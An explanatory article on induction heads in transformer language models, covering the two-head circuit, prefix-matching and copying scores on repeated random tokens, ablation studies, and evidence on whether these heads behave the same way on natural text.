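# Induction Heads: From Repeated Random Tokens to Natural Text and In-Context Learning

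## What is an induction head, and how is one found?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. It finds an earlier occurrence of the word or word fragment the model has just read, and raises the probability that whatever followed it then will come next again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Tavener" once and the model has just read "Mrs" for the second time, an induction head raises the probability of "Tavener". Researchers write the pattern as [A][B] ... [A] → [B].

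Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analyzing very small models at the AI company Anthropic. Within three months, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the same heads might account for most of what language models of any size learn from their prompts.

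Researchers usually find induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of that string. They credit the heads that stand out on this test with much of what models do with ordinary prompts, although web pages and books do not look like repeated random strings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that people study the insides of models partly to predict what models will do in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that held on random strings but failed on prose would give false confidence about how models handle the text people actually give them.

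### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A word's token usually includes the space before it, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Ralph" right after an opening quotation mark becomes two, "R" and "alph".

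At every position, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability was 0.5, 4.6 nats if it was 0.01, and zero if it was 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

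Each position has a long vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits. In a standard transformer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform each position's vector separately, and attention heads move information from one position to another. Every layer has several attention heads working in parallel.

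An attention head has a query-key circuit, which determines where it attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. In the query-key circuit, the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key is large when the two vectors point the same way, and softmax turns these dot products into attention weights that sum to one. In the output-value circuit, each attended position supplies a value vector, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at the current position. If x is the residual stream, the attention pattern is A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), and the effect of an attended token depends only on the product W_O W_V. An experimenter can therefore freeze a head's attention pattern and study its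 output alone, or freeze the output computation and study the pattern alone.

### Why one layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues simplified their models by leaving out the MLP layers. A model with only one attention layer is then a large table of what they call skip-trigrams. A head attends from the current token to an earlier one, and the pair changes the odds of a third token coming next. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely.

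Many of these one-layer heads copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's predicted probability of coming next. By the paper's measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model did this. But these heads attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, given the statistics of the training text. One variant is close to an induction head. When the current token is the fragment "R", it attends back to " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph".

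A one-layer attention head cannot use what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The right continuation of "lamp river ... seven cloud ... lamp" is "river", while the right continuation of "lamp cloud ... seven river ... lamp" is "cloud". At the final "lamp", the head computes each attention score from the current token and the candidate token. The candidates are the same in both texts, so apart from differences of position, which don't help if the pair can appear anywhere, the head scores them identically and produces the same output for both. Olsson and colleagues note in a footnote that the score has to depend on the token before the attended one, and that information is absent from the attended position unless an earlier head has written it there.

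In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) defined a formal version of the task. At each position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task on inputs of length n only if h·m·p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension, and precision that grows like the logarithm of n.

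The proof treats the model's computation as communication between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob holds the number of the one bit he needs. They build an input in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's markers. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he needs and zeros before the others. The input ends in another question mark, where the correct induction output is the bit Bob needs. Because a head's output is a weighted average, Alice can compress the contribution of all her tokens into a few numbers per head, about h·m·p bits in total. But she must send at least k bits for Bob to be able to recover any bit he chooses. So h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to k, which is about half the length of the input.

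The claim that a one-layer model cannot do it therefore applies only to models of a reasonable size. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for a harder version, Markov chains of any order, where the next token depends on the last k tokens instead of only the last one.

### The two-head mechanism

The circuit Elhage and colleagues found uses two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Ralph", split into the tokens "R" and "alph", and the model has just reached a second "R".

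1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the position before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the first "alph" now holds two facts, that the token here is "alph" and that the token before it was "R". The two do not collide, because a head writes into a small part of a much larger vector.
2. At the second "R", a head in a later layer computes its query from the current token, "R".
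3. The same head computes its keys from the marks that the previous-token head left behind. The key at "alph" therefore encodes "R". Query and key match, and the later head attends to "alph".
4. The later head's output-value circuit reads the identity of the attended token and raises the logit of "alph".

The later head is the induction head. It relies on the shift in step 3, where a search for "R" leads to the token after "R" because each key encodes the token before it. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of link K-composition, since the output of one head feeds the keys of another. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

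No step depends on which tokens A and B are, so the circuit can complete a pair that never appeared side by side in any training document. A skip-trigram head, by contrast, can learn to complete "keep ... in mind" only if that pattern appeared in training.

The evidence came from the model's weights. If the account is right, the matrix that compares queries with the shifted keys should favour identical tokens, and the output-value matrix should map each token onto itself. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. For every induction head in the model, both sets of eigenvalues were strongly positive. The researchers address the concern that this test is circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition does not by itself make the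 eigenvalues positive. They also acknowledge that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

A software bug had distorted the paper's diagram of which heads compose with which. The paper now has a corrected version, but the error makes a check from outside Anthropic useful. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper that induction heads reliably appeared in his group's two-layer models, and that K-composition with a previous-token head dominated the heads' query-key circuits.

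Some two-layer models develop a variant of the minimal circuit in which a first-layer head attends further back than one token, which lets the later head match on more than a single token of context. Elhage and colleagues note that a model that stores position information in the residual stream could produce the same behaviour with a different algorithm based on positions.

### Two definitions

That last possibility is one reason to distinguish two definitions. The mechanistic definition comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on a two-layer, attention-only model. It defines an induction head as the second half of the circuit just described, with keys that carry information about the previous token and an output that copies the attended token. A researcher has to examine the weights to apply this definition.

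In a large model with MLP layers that becomes very hard, and Olsson and colleagues, several of whom had written the first paper, changed course. They admitted having been "a bit vague" before about what exactly counts as an induction head. Their replacement is behavioural. An induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- prefix matching, which means that it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token;
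- copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head can pass this test by any mechanism. Most of the later literature uses "induction head" in this behavioural sense, and it is clearer to reserve "two-head mechanism" for the circuit. Whether the heads that pass the test are the same ones that use this mechanism is an empirical question. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures. For large models, Elhage and colleagues had asserted that K-composition with a previous-token head is again the basic building block, but they left the details to the later paper, in which Olsson and colleagues describe weight analysis at that scale as much more complicated. The behavioural definition is therefore easy to apply to large models, but the evidence about mechanism is weaker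 there.

### Why random tokens?

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the same token as an induction head without being one. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head would attend to the earlier "sat" because it followed "cat" before. A simple copying head, like those in one-layer models, might attend to it because "sat" is the sort of word that follows "cat" in English. Olsson and colleagues say they use random sequences for this reason.

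Random tokens have no grammar, topic or familiar phrases to help a model predict the next one. During the first copy, with a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, even an ideal predictor would have a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8 nats, at each position. During the second copy, a model can bring its loss close to zero by using the repetition alone. Elhage and colleagues called repeated random tokens probably the hardest test for an induction head, because the usual statistics about which token follows which are useless. They had first examined the heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and warned that attention patterns on one well-known passage reveal little about how a head behaves in general.

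Repeated random tokens are unlike anything in the pretraining data, the mix of web pages, books and code on which a model first trains. They remove everything except repetition that a head might respond to. The test can therefore show that a head is able to match and copy when repetition is the only cue, but not how much of what the head does on a newspaper article is matching and copying.

### Scoring a head

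The prefix-matching score, which many papers simply call the induction score, puts a number on the first property. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it out in full. Let the first copy of the random sequence fill positions 1 to N and the second copy positions N+1 to 2N, and let a(i, j) be the attention that the head pays from position i to position j. Then

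$$\text{score} = \frac{a(N+1,\,2) + a(N+2,\,3) + \dots + a(2N-1,\,N)}{N-1}$$

The token at position i in the second copy also appears at position i−N in the first, where the next token is at i−N+1. The score is the average attention from position i to position i−N+1. The sum stops at i = 2N−1 because the last token of the first copy has no successor within that copy.

For example, if N = 4, the sequence could be "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven cloud", and the sum runs over positions 5, 6 and 7. The attention values in this example are invented.

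| Position i | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Target position (i − 3) | Attention to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 1 | 2 (river) | 0.9 |
| 6 | river | 2 | 3 (seven) | 0.8 |
| 7 | seven | 3 | 4 (cloud) | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would get (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) / 3, or about 0.17. That baseline shrinks as the sequence grows, to about 0.0007 at N = 1,000, the length Bajaj and colleagues used.

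Olsson and colleagues used a slightly different procedure. They drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times after a start-of-sequence token, and averaged over ten such examples. They use "prefix matching" to mean attention to the token that induction would predict next, the same target as in the formula. The paper's description, as corrected in September 2022, refers to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one. Taken literally, this means the token before the match, but the next sentence in the paper makes the intended target clear.

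The formula measures attention at only one fixed distance, N−1 positions back, so a head that always attended exactly that far back would score a perfect 1 without matching any tokens. Varying N from run to run would expose such a head.

The scores form a continuum, so any cut-off is a choice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 of them in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters on sequences of 128 tokens. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the top head in each of eight small open models scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, and say that most heads within a model score alike. If those are averages over all heads, a 0.3 threshold would make the typical Mistral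 head an induction head, which fits poorly with the other two papers' results. The models and sequence lengths differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but absolute scores from different papers can't be safely compared.

Researchers still use the random-token score to check other measures. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) proposes a number, ρ, that can be computed without any input text. It is low when a head's matching hardly involves the model's position encoding. Across four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between ρ and the induction score ranges from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model fall in the lowest 7 to 30% of ρ values. Many other heads also have a low ρ, so it can narrow the search for induction heads but can't replace the random-token test.

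The copying score measures the second property. Olsson and colleagues compute it on 25 non-repeating random tokens. They convert what the head adds to the residual stream directly into changes in the logits, subtract the average change, and keep only the increases. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase across all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 (only other tokens gain) to 1 (only the attended token gains). They mistakenly left out the start-of-sequence token, which gave some heads that did prefix matching on real text misleadingly low scores on the test sequences.

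Heads with a positive prefix-matching score also tend to have a positive copying score, especially those with the highest prefix-matching scores. Perhaps for that reason, later work often measures only attention. Bajaj and colleagues, for example, rank heads using only the formula above. That formula measures where a head attends but not what it writes, so it remains an assumption that the selected heads also copy.

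### Ablation and activation patching

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither score establishes that the model depends on the head. It then turns to the standard way to test for dependence, ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with an average, which disturbs the rest of the network less.

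Removing an early head can also change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues therefore distinguish a full ablation, which allows these changes, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which prevents them. To preserve the patterns, they run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again without the head while forcing all the other heads to use their recorded patterns. This removes only the information that the head passed along. A previous-token head looks fairly unimportant under this method, even where the circuit would stop working without it, because the recorded patterns still include its contribution to the later head's attention.

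*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), by Aditya Singh and colleagues, used the same idea to separate the roles of two layers. The team trained small transformers to label a handwritten character by finding its match among labelled examples earlier in the input. *Induction*, by Demidov and Goswami (2024), describes this set-up for students. The team then cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first layer of the trained model affected the output almost entirely through the second layer.

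Ablation results need a comparison because removing any component may do some damage. *Reading Without a Reader* compares removing the top induction head with removing 24 random heads and with removing the MLP block in the same layer. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, zeroing the induction head lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41, and zeroing the MLP block lowered it by 2.16. The head mattered for copying, but so did the MLP block, which moves no information between positions. Olsson and colleagues also note that in models with MLPs, removing a head can break later neurons by shifting their inputs, even if the head had no meaningful role, and that removing one of two heads that do the same job may show no effect.

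Unlike ablation, which deletes a component's activation, activation patching replaces it. The experimenter records the component's activation on one prompt, the donor, and inserts it while the model processes another, the receiver. If the output shifts toward what the model would produce on the donor prompt, the inserted activation carried the relevant information.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted activations from one random token sequence (the donor) into the model's run on another (the receiver). Each sequence had 25 tokens and was given twice. The induction score stayed at 110 to 112% of its normal value, so the heads still attended to the same positions. But the prediction switched to the donor's token, which got a probability of 0.44 to 0.57, while the probability of the receiver's own token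 fell to nearly zero. Inserting a random vector of the same size reduced the induction score to 30%. The donor's activations changed the content at the positions the heads read from but not the matching, as one would expect if where a head attends and what it writes are separate operations.

### Two senses of in-context learning

A model's predictions improve as it reads further into a prompt, even though its weights do not change. This is called in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two different measurements.

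The better known is few-shot learning, in which the prompt holds a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model is judged on whether it gets a new case right. Some few-shot tasks are close to the random-token test. Bajaj and colleagues gave models ten lists of 14 random letters. Each of the first nine was followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the tenth itself. In other tasks, such as translation, the answer doesn't appear anywhere in the prompt.

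Olsson and colleagues chose the broader token-loss measure, which is a model's average loss at token 50 of a text minus its average loss at token 500. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their published scores are negative.) The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but they report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Token 50 comes late enough for the language and type of document to be clear, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token texts they used. The gap in their models was about 0.4 nats, so the right token was typically about one and a half times as probable at token 500 as at token 50.

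This measure doesn't require choosing a task, but it also doesn't show which ability is responsible for an improvement. Because it is a difference, it can increase when parts of the model are removed, as Olsson and colleagues found for most heads other than induction heads. Their likely explanation is that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge and from the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

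The two measurements also don't always change together. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removing induction heads worsened the token-loss measure more, while removing function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, hurt few-shot performance more. Evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning by one measure is therefore not automatically evidence that they do by the other.

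### The hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that, in large enough models, the same heads that complete exact repetitions also complete patterns by similarity. They write this as [A*][B*] ... [A] → [B], where A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B in the model's internal representation. If A and A* are the same word in two languages, and so are B and B*, such a head would translate a sentence word by word. They also propose that these circuits supply most in-context learning in large models, by the token-loss measure.

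The mechanism makes the first half plausible. Matching is a dot product between vectors, and similar tokens can have similar vectors, so a key that encodes a near-synonym of the current token may partially match it. Copying can also be approximate. Even in one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw that attending to a token raised the probability of that token and, slightly, of similar ones. An exact copier therefore needs only a small change to match and copy approximately, provided that later layers work with representations of meaning instead of bare tokens.

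Either half of the claim could be true without the other. Induction heads might do some fuzzy copying but contribute little to in-context learning as a whole. Or fuzzy copying might be the main source of in-context learning but be done by heads that score poorly on repeated random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues called their case circumstantial and graded it themselves, by type of model and by the strength of the claim:

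| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The grades are lower towards the right of the table, where the models that people use are. The table draws on 34 transformers, more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and the observation that induction heads appear suddenly, early in training, just as the token-loss gap opens up. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in the small models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the size of the model, and they did not attempt it for their six full-scale models.

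## Do heads found on random tokens do the same thing in natural text?

Researchers like to test models on repeated random tokens because repetition is the only cue a model can use. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which relates induction heads to experiments on human recall, gives this as one reason for using the test.

Some interpretability researchers see the same property as a weakness. On a web page, a head can use grammar, the topic, the names mentioned so far and the layout of the document as well as repetition, and it might combine these in complicated ways. If an experimenter removes everything but repetition, the head may fall back on matching and copying because nothing else helps. The experimenter would then mistake the fallback for the head's normal behaviour. These researchers argue that nobody should characterise a neuron from its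 response to one narrow kind of input, and that the same applies to attention heads.

### Misdescribed heads and missed heads

The objection contains two independent claims. The first is that the test misdescribes some heads, because a head can score high on random tokens but do something different, or much more, on real text. The second is that the test misses heads that depend heavily on context in real text but have no induction fallback, because they score low and researchers overlook them.

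To look for misdescribed heads, a researcher examines how heads that score high on random tokens behave on real text. To look for missed heads, a researcher has to start from real text, find out which heads matter there, and then check their random-token scores. Most of the published work starts from the high scorers, so it provides little evidence about missed heads.

Tests on repeated random tokens also don't distinguish heads that match one token from heads that match several. In "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven cloud", a head at the second "river" attends to the first "seven" whether it matches only "river" or the pair "lamp river". Both kinds of head get a perfect score, but they would behave differently in a novel where "river" appears thirty times after different words. Experiments with causal scrubbing, a method for testing how much of a head's behaviour a proposed explanation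 recovers, suggest that some induction heads do match more than one token.

### Induction heads that feed other heads

The best-documented example of an induction head with an unexpected function comes from a single sentence pattern. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

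The researchers traced the answer backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output along one chosen route only. The donor was a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that route mattered. They repeated this for the heads that fed the important heads, and so on back through the network. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and induction heads have a minor part in it:

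1. A previous-token head marks the word "went" with the name before it, "John".
2. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went". This is exactly where the random-token test would have them attend.
3. Their output tells later heads that "John" is a repeated name, and where it first occurred.
4. At the final "to", another group of heads picks up this information from the second "John" and steers a last group, the name movers, away from both Johns.
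5. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The two-head mechanism is present here, including the previous-token head. But the circuit uses the match itself as a sign that a name has occurred twice, and doesn't use the continuation "went". Other heads in the circuit, which attend directly from the second "John" to the first, provide the same sign without induction. Wang and colleagues list among their main lessons that known structures were "used in unexpected ways".

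The example only partly supports the objection, because the heads' attention matches their label. Both of the paper's performance measures concern the choice of name at the end of the sentence, so they can't show whether the same heads also push the model toward "went" immediately after the second "John", which is quite possible. The safest reading is that the heads have a second use on real sentences, one that would have been hard to predict from random tokens.

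The name movers are better evidence of misdescription. Two of them, along with two of the circuit's induction heads, rank in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both prefix matching and copying, so all four are induction heads by the behavioural definition. But in these sentences the name movers act at "to" and attend to "Mary", even though the earlier "to" was followed by "the store". They are copying a name that other heads have selected, not matching a prefix. The random-token test therefore gives the same label to heads that do two quite different jobs.

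This evidence is narrow, though, because it covers one small model and sentences from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues also report that their circuit fails the most demanding of their tests, so some of what the model does with these sentences remains unexplained.

### Heads that use context but score low

There is one direct piece of evidence for missed heads, also from GPT-2 small. A group connected with Redwood Research measured how much each head depends on distant context. They replaced the head's input with one in which the distant text came from another, randomly chosen document, and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended strongly on distant context despite having low induction scores.

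This result comes from an informal account without figures, so we can't tell how many such heads there were or how large the effect was. The researchers also did not know what the heads were doing. The heads might perform a variant of induction that random tokens don't trigger, or they might track something unrelated, such as the subject of the document. If they track the subject, they use context but aren't induction heads, so the test was arguably never meant to find them.

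Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also started from real text, though they mainly studied fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a particular task. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each. They estimated which 400 connections inside each model mattered most for the task and listed the attention heads at either end of those connections. They then compared these heads with the ones identified by a test on repeated random tokens.

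The overlap was small, ranging from zero in three of the six Llama-2-7B cases to 16.66% for GPT-2 small on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Three of the four models had their highest overlap on question answering, which makes sense because the answers appear in the passage.

These percentages are Jaccard overlaps, meaning the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For GPT-2 small on CoQA, there were 24 induction heads and 109 important heads, so the overlap could not have exceeded 22% even if every induction head had been important. The 16.66% overlap implies that 19 of the 24 were important, but a random choice of 24 heads would have included about 18 important ones, because 109 is three quarters of the model's 144 heads. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were among the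 80 important ones, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

In GPT-2 small, a head's induction score did not predict whether it mattered on these tasks, and for film reviews, heads with higher scores tended to matter less. The film review result is unsurprising, since a review contains little to copy. The importance scores are approximate because Li and colleagues estimate the effect of corrupting each connection from gradients, although they did confirm that corrupting the top 400 connections together does much more damage than corrupting 400 random ones. Still, the comparison rules out using the random-token test as a general way to find heads that matter.

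### Removing the heads on web text

The most direct evidence against the objection comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint. Xu identified heads on synthetic input, then removed them while the model processed OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. If the heads perform induction only when the input has no other usable patterns, removing them should do no special harm to copying on web pages.

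The synthetic input differs slightly from the standard test. Each of 2,000 sequences had 256 tokens and contained a random pair A B somewhere in filler, with a second A at the end. Xu measured how strongly each head attended from the last A to the earlier B, and kept the heads for which this was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. In OLMoE, an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, four of the 256 heads met this threshold. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers.

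On OpenWebText, removing the four heads reduced top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is the right token) 7.5 times as much as removing the random heads did, and reduced the right token's logit 13.5 times as much. Xu concludes that the circuit found on synthetic input is the one that performs induction on real text, and reports an effect in the same direction for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

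The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Xu tested positions where the correct next token had appeared earlier in the text. Induction is much stricter, because the earlier appearance must also come right after a copy of the current token. Under Xu's condition, a second "the" would qualify after almost any word. Such repeats are common, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. The heads evidently help the model when the answer is in the context, but they may do so by matching prefixes or by some of the richer processing suggested in the objection.

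The control is also weak. Xu reports the natural-text results only as ratios, and a ratio can be large because its denominator is small. The results on the synthetic sequences were less favorable. OLMoE's accuracy there fell from 4.80% to 0% without the four heads and to 1.30% without the random heads, so removing the random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers that are somewhat involved in induction.

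Chance may also play a part. Each control in the paper uses a single random draw. In an appendix, Xu repeated the control with eight more draws, matched to a somewhat larger set of heads. OLMoE's accuracy after the removal ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%, and on average it was higher than before. Given that much variation on synthetic input, the 7.5 on web text could easily have been 3 or 20 with a different draw.

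Many models predict the second copy of a repeated random string nearly perfectly, but the models in this study almost always failed the one-pair version. OLMoE gave 96 correct answers out of 2,000 (4.80%), and OLMo 1B, a related model, gave 20. The circuit that Xu identifies therefore produces a behaviour that the models seldom show in this setting.

Four of the 256 heads were chosen without using any natural text, yet ablating them harmed performance on web pages more than ablating their neighbours did. This result is hard to reconcile with the objection that these heads do nothing to help with repeated material in real text.

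### Scoring heads on well-formed prompts

Another test for misdescription is to compute the prefix-matching score on meaningful input and check whether the same heads score highest. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) does this with SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on a mix of text and speech. The model also receives speech as tokens, each representing 25 milliseconds of sound.

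The task was to read a sentence aloud. Each prompt contained written example sentences, each followed by its spoken version, and then a new written sentence for the model to speak. To apply the usual score to meaningful text, the researchers measured how much attention each head paid from every repeated token in the prompt to the token after its earlier occurrence. They averaged the results over 120 prompts, and separately ran the standard test with 25 random sequences of 50 tokens, each given four times.

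Pouw and colleagues report that the two methods gave a similar distribution of scores across heads, and infer that heads that match prefixes strongly on random sequences behave similarly on well-formed input. They give no correlation between the two sets of scores, so the reader has to judge the similarity from plots. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that the random-token test identifies heads that also match prefixes in meaningful text.

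The researchers then removed the 50 heads with the highest scores for text and, separately, the 50 with the highest scores for speech. The two groups shared 25 heads. Removing either group badly damaged the model's ability to learn the task from the examples, while removing 50 random heads had a small effect. Removing the 50 heads that attended most to randomly chosen earlier tokens even improved performance slightly, perhaps because those heads interfere with the task. Removing only the 25 heads specific to speech did about as much damage as removing all 50 speech heads, whereas removing the 25 specific to text did less.

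Pouw and colleagues chose which heads to ablate by their scores on the prompts, so the ablations are weaker evidence about the random-token test than they seem. The link to random tokens is that the plots look similar. The prompts also differ substantially from natural text. They are short made-up sentences such as "the boy judged the adult", in a fixed format with the word "stop" after each one. The example sentences deliberately share no words with the sentence to be spoken, so in the written text only the format markers recur from an example to the target. A head's average attention to the induction target shows that it matches prefixes when it can, but not what it does with the rest of its attention, where the complicated context processing would be.

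Both this study and Xu's used zero ablation. Wang and colleagues had found that method noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead. Comparing the results with those for random heads only partly addresses the problem, because some heads have a larger average output than others.

### How the label depends on the procedure

These studies select induction heads in different ways. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use a procedure that Pouw and colleagues adopted for their random sequences. The table compares it with the other studies' procedures.

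| Study | Input | Rule for selecting heads | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 random tokens, four times over | score of 0.3 or more | about 3% in Llama-3-8B |
| *Copy-Paste Language Models* | 64 random tokens, twice | score above 0.3 | 13 to 15 in standard 1.7-billion-parameter models |
| Li and colleagues | 50 random tokens, twice | elbow of the score curve, with limits at 0.1 and 0.3 | 24 to 26 of 144 in GPT-2 small |
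| Xu | one random pair, repeated in filler | 50 times a baseline | 3 of 128 in Pythia 1B |
| Pouw and colleagues | prompts with speech and text | top 50 per type of token | 50 by construction |

A fixed cut-off such as 0.3 can select many heads in one model and few in another. A top-50 rule always selects 50, even if the fiftieth does almost no matching. The elbow rule instead bases the cut-off on the shape of the score curve. Li and colleagues sort the heads by score, draw a straight line from the first point on the curve to the last, and cut where the curve is furthest from that line, looking only among the top 20% of heads. They then adjust the cut if necessary to exclude heads below 0.1 and include all heads above 0.3. For example, if 25 heads score above 0.1 and 12 score above 0.3, an elbow at rank 40 gives 25 induction heads, and an elbow at rank 8 gives 12.

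With a rule like this, a small change in the shape of the curve can change the count considerably. Li and colleagues counted 15 induction heads in Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and between 49 and 61 after fine-tuning on the other five datasets. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may have weakened dozens of heads, but it is at least as likely that the elbow of the curve moved.

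Xu's results show how much the number of induction heads counted in a single model depends on the criterion. Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads at 50 times the baseline, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. A looser criterion, which requires only that a head beat 99% of the scores obtained with random target positions, counts 33 heads, or 25.8% of the model's total. Removing the top 3 eliminated 94% of the model's success on the synthetic task, and eliminating the rest required removing all 11. So any reasonable criterion would find the core heads, but the total depends on how many of the less involved heads it includes.

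Converting one rule into another is also difficult because Xu describes the baseline in two ways. The first is an even spread of attention over the other positions. In a 256-token input, this would limit any head to 255 times the baseline, but the paper reports an induction head at 681. The second is the head's actual attention to other positions, which would allow such values. If that means the average over all of them, 50 times the baseline corresponds to an attention weight of about 0.16, roughly half of a 0.3 cut-off.

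Induction heads often do other things too. One head in Pythia 410M attends mainly to the first token of the text, as heads often do when they are otherwise inactive, and Xu's scheme labels it accordingly. If each head received only one label, this one would not be counted as an induction head, even though its induction score is 124 times the baseline and removing it alone halved the model's success on the synthetic task.

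Studies also differ in which tokens they sample. Crosbie and Shutova leave out the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens. Xu draws from vocabulary numbers 100 to 10,000, and Li and colleagues from 100 upwards, to avoid tokens with special functions. In an informal experiment on a two-layer, attention-only model, the strength of induction varied widely from one token to the next, but was fairly high for nearly all of them. Pouw and colleagues found that SpiritLM's scores differed between text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture, although much the same heads stood out. The choice of tokens is therefore unlikely to change which heads score highest, but it can push a borderline head over a threshold.

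Xu followed a GPT-2-sized model as its training data changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the 50-times threshold before and after, so this change of data seems to have had little effect on which heads were labeled induction heads. This is a mild test, because both corpora consist of English web text and the second stage of training was short.

### Scores that measure only attention

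Every rule in the table uses attention alone and leaves out the copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) explains this choice by citing earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who pruned heads in order of their copying scores, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost in a straight line from the first heads removed. Copying ability therefore seems to be spread over nearly all heads, which makes the score little use for singling out a few. Crosbie and Shutova make the same argument.

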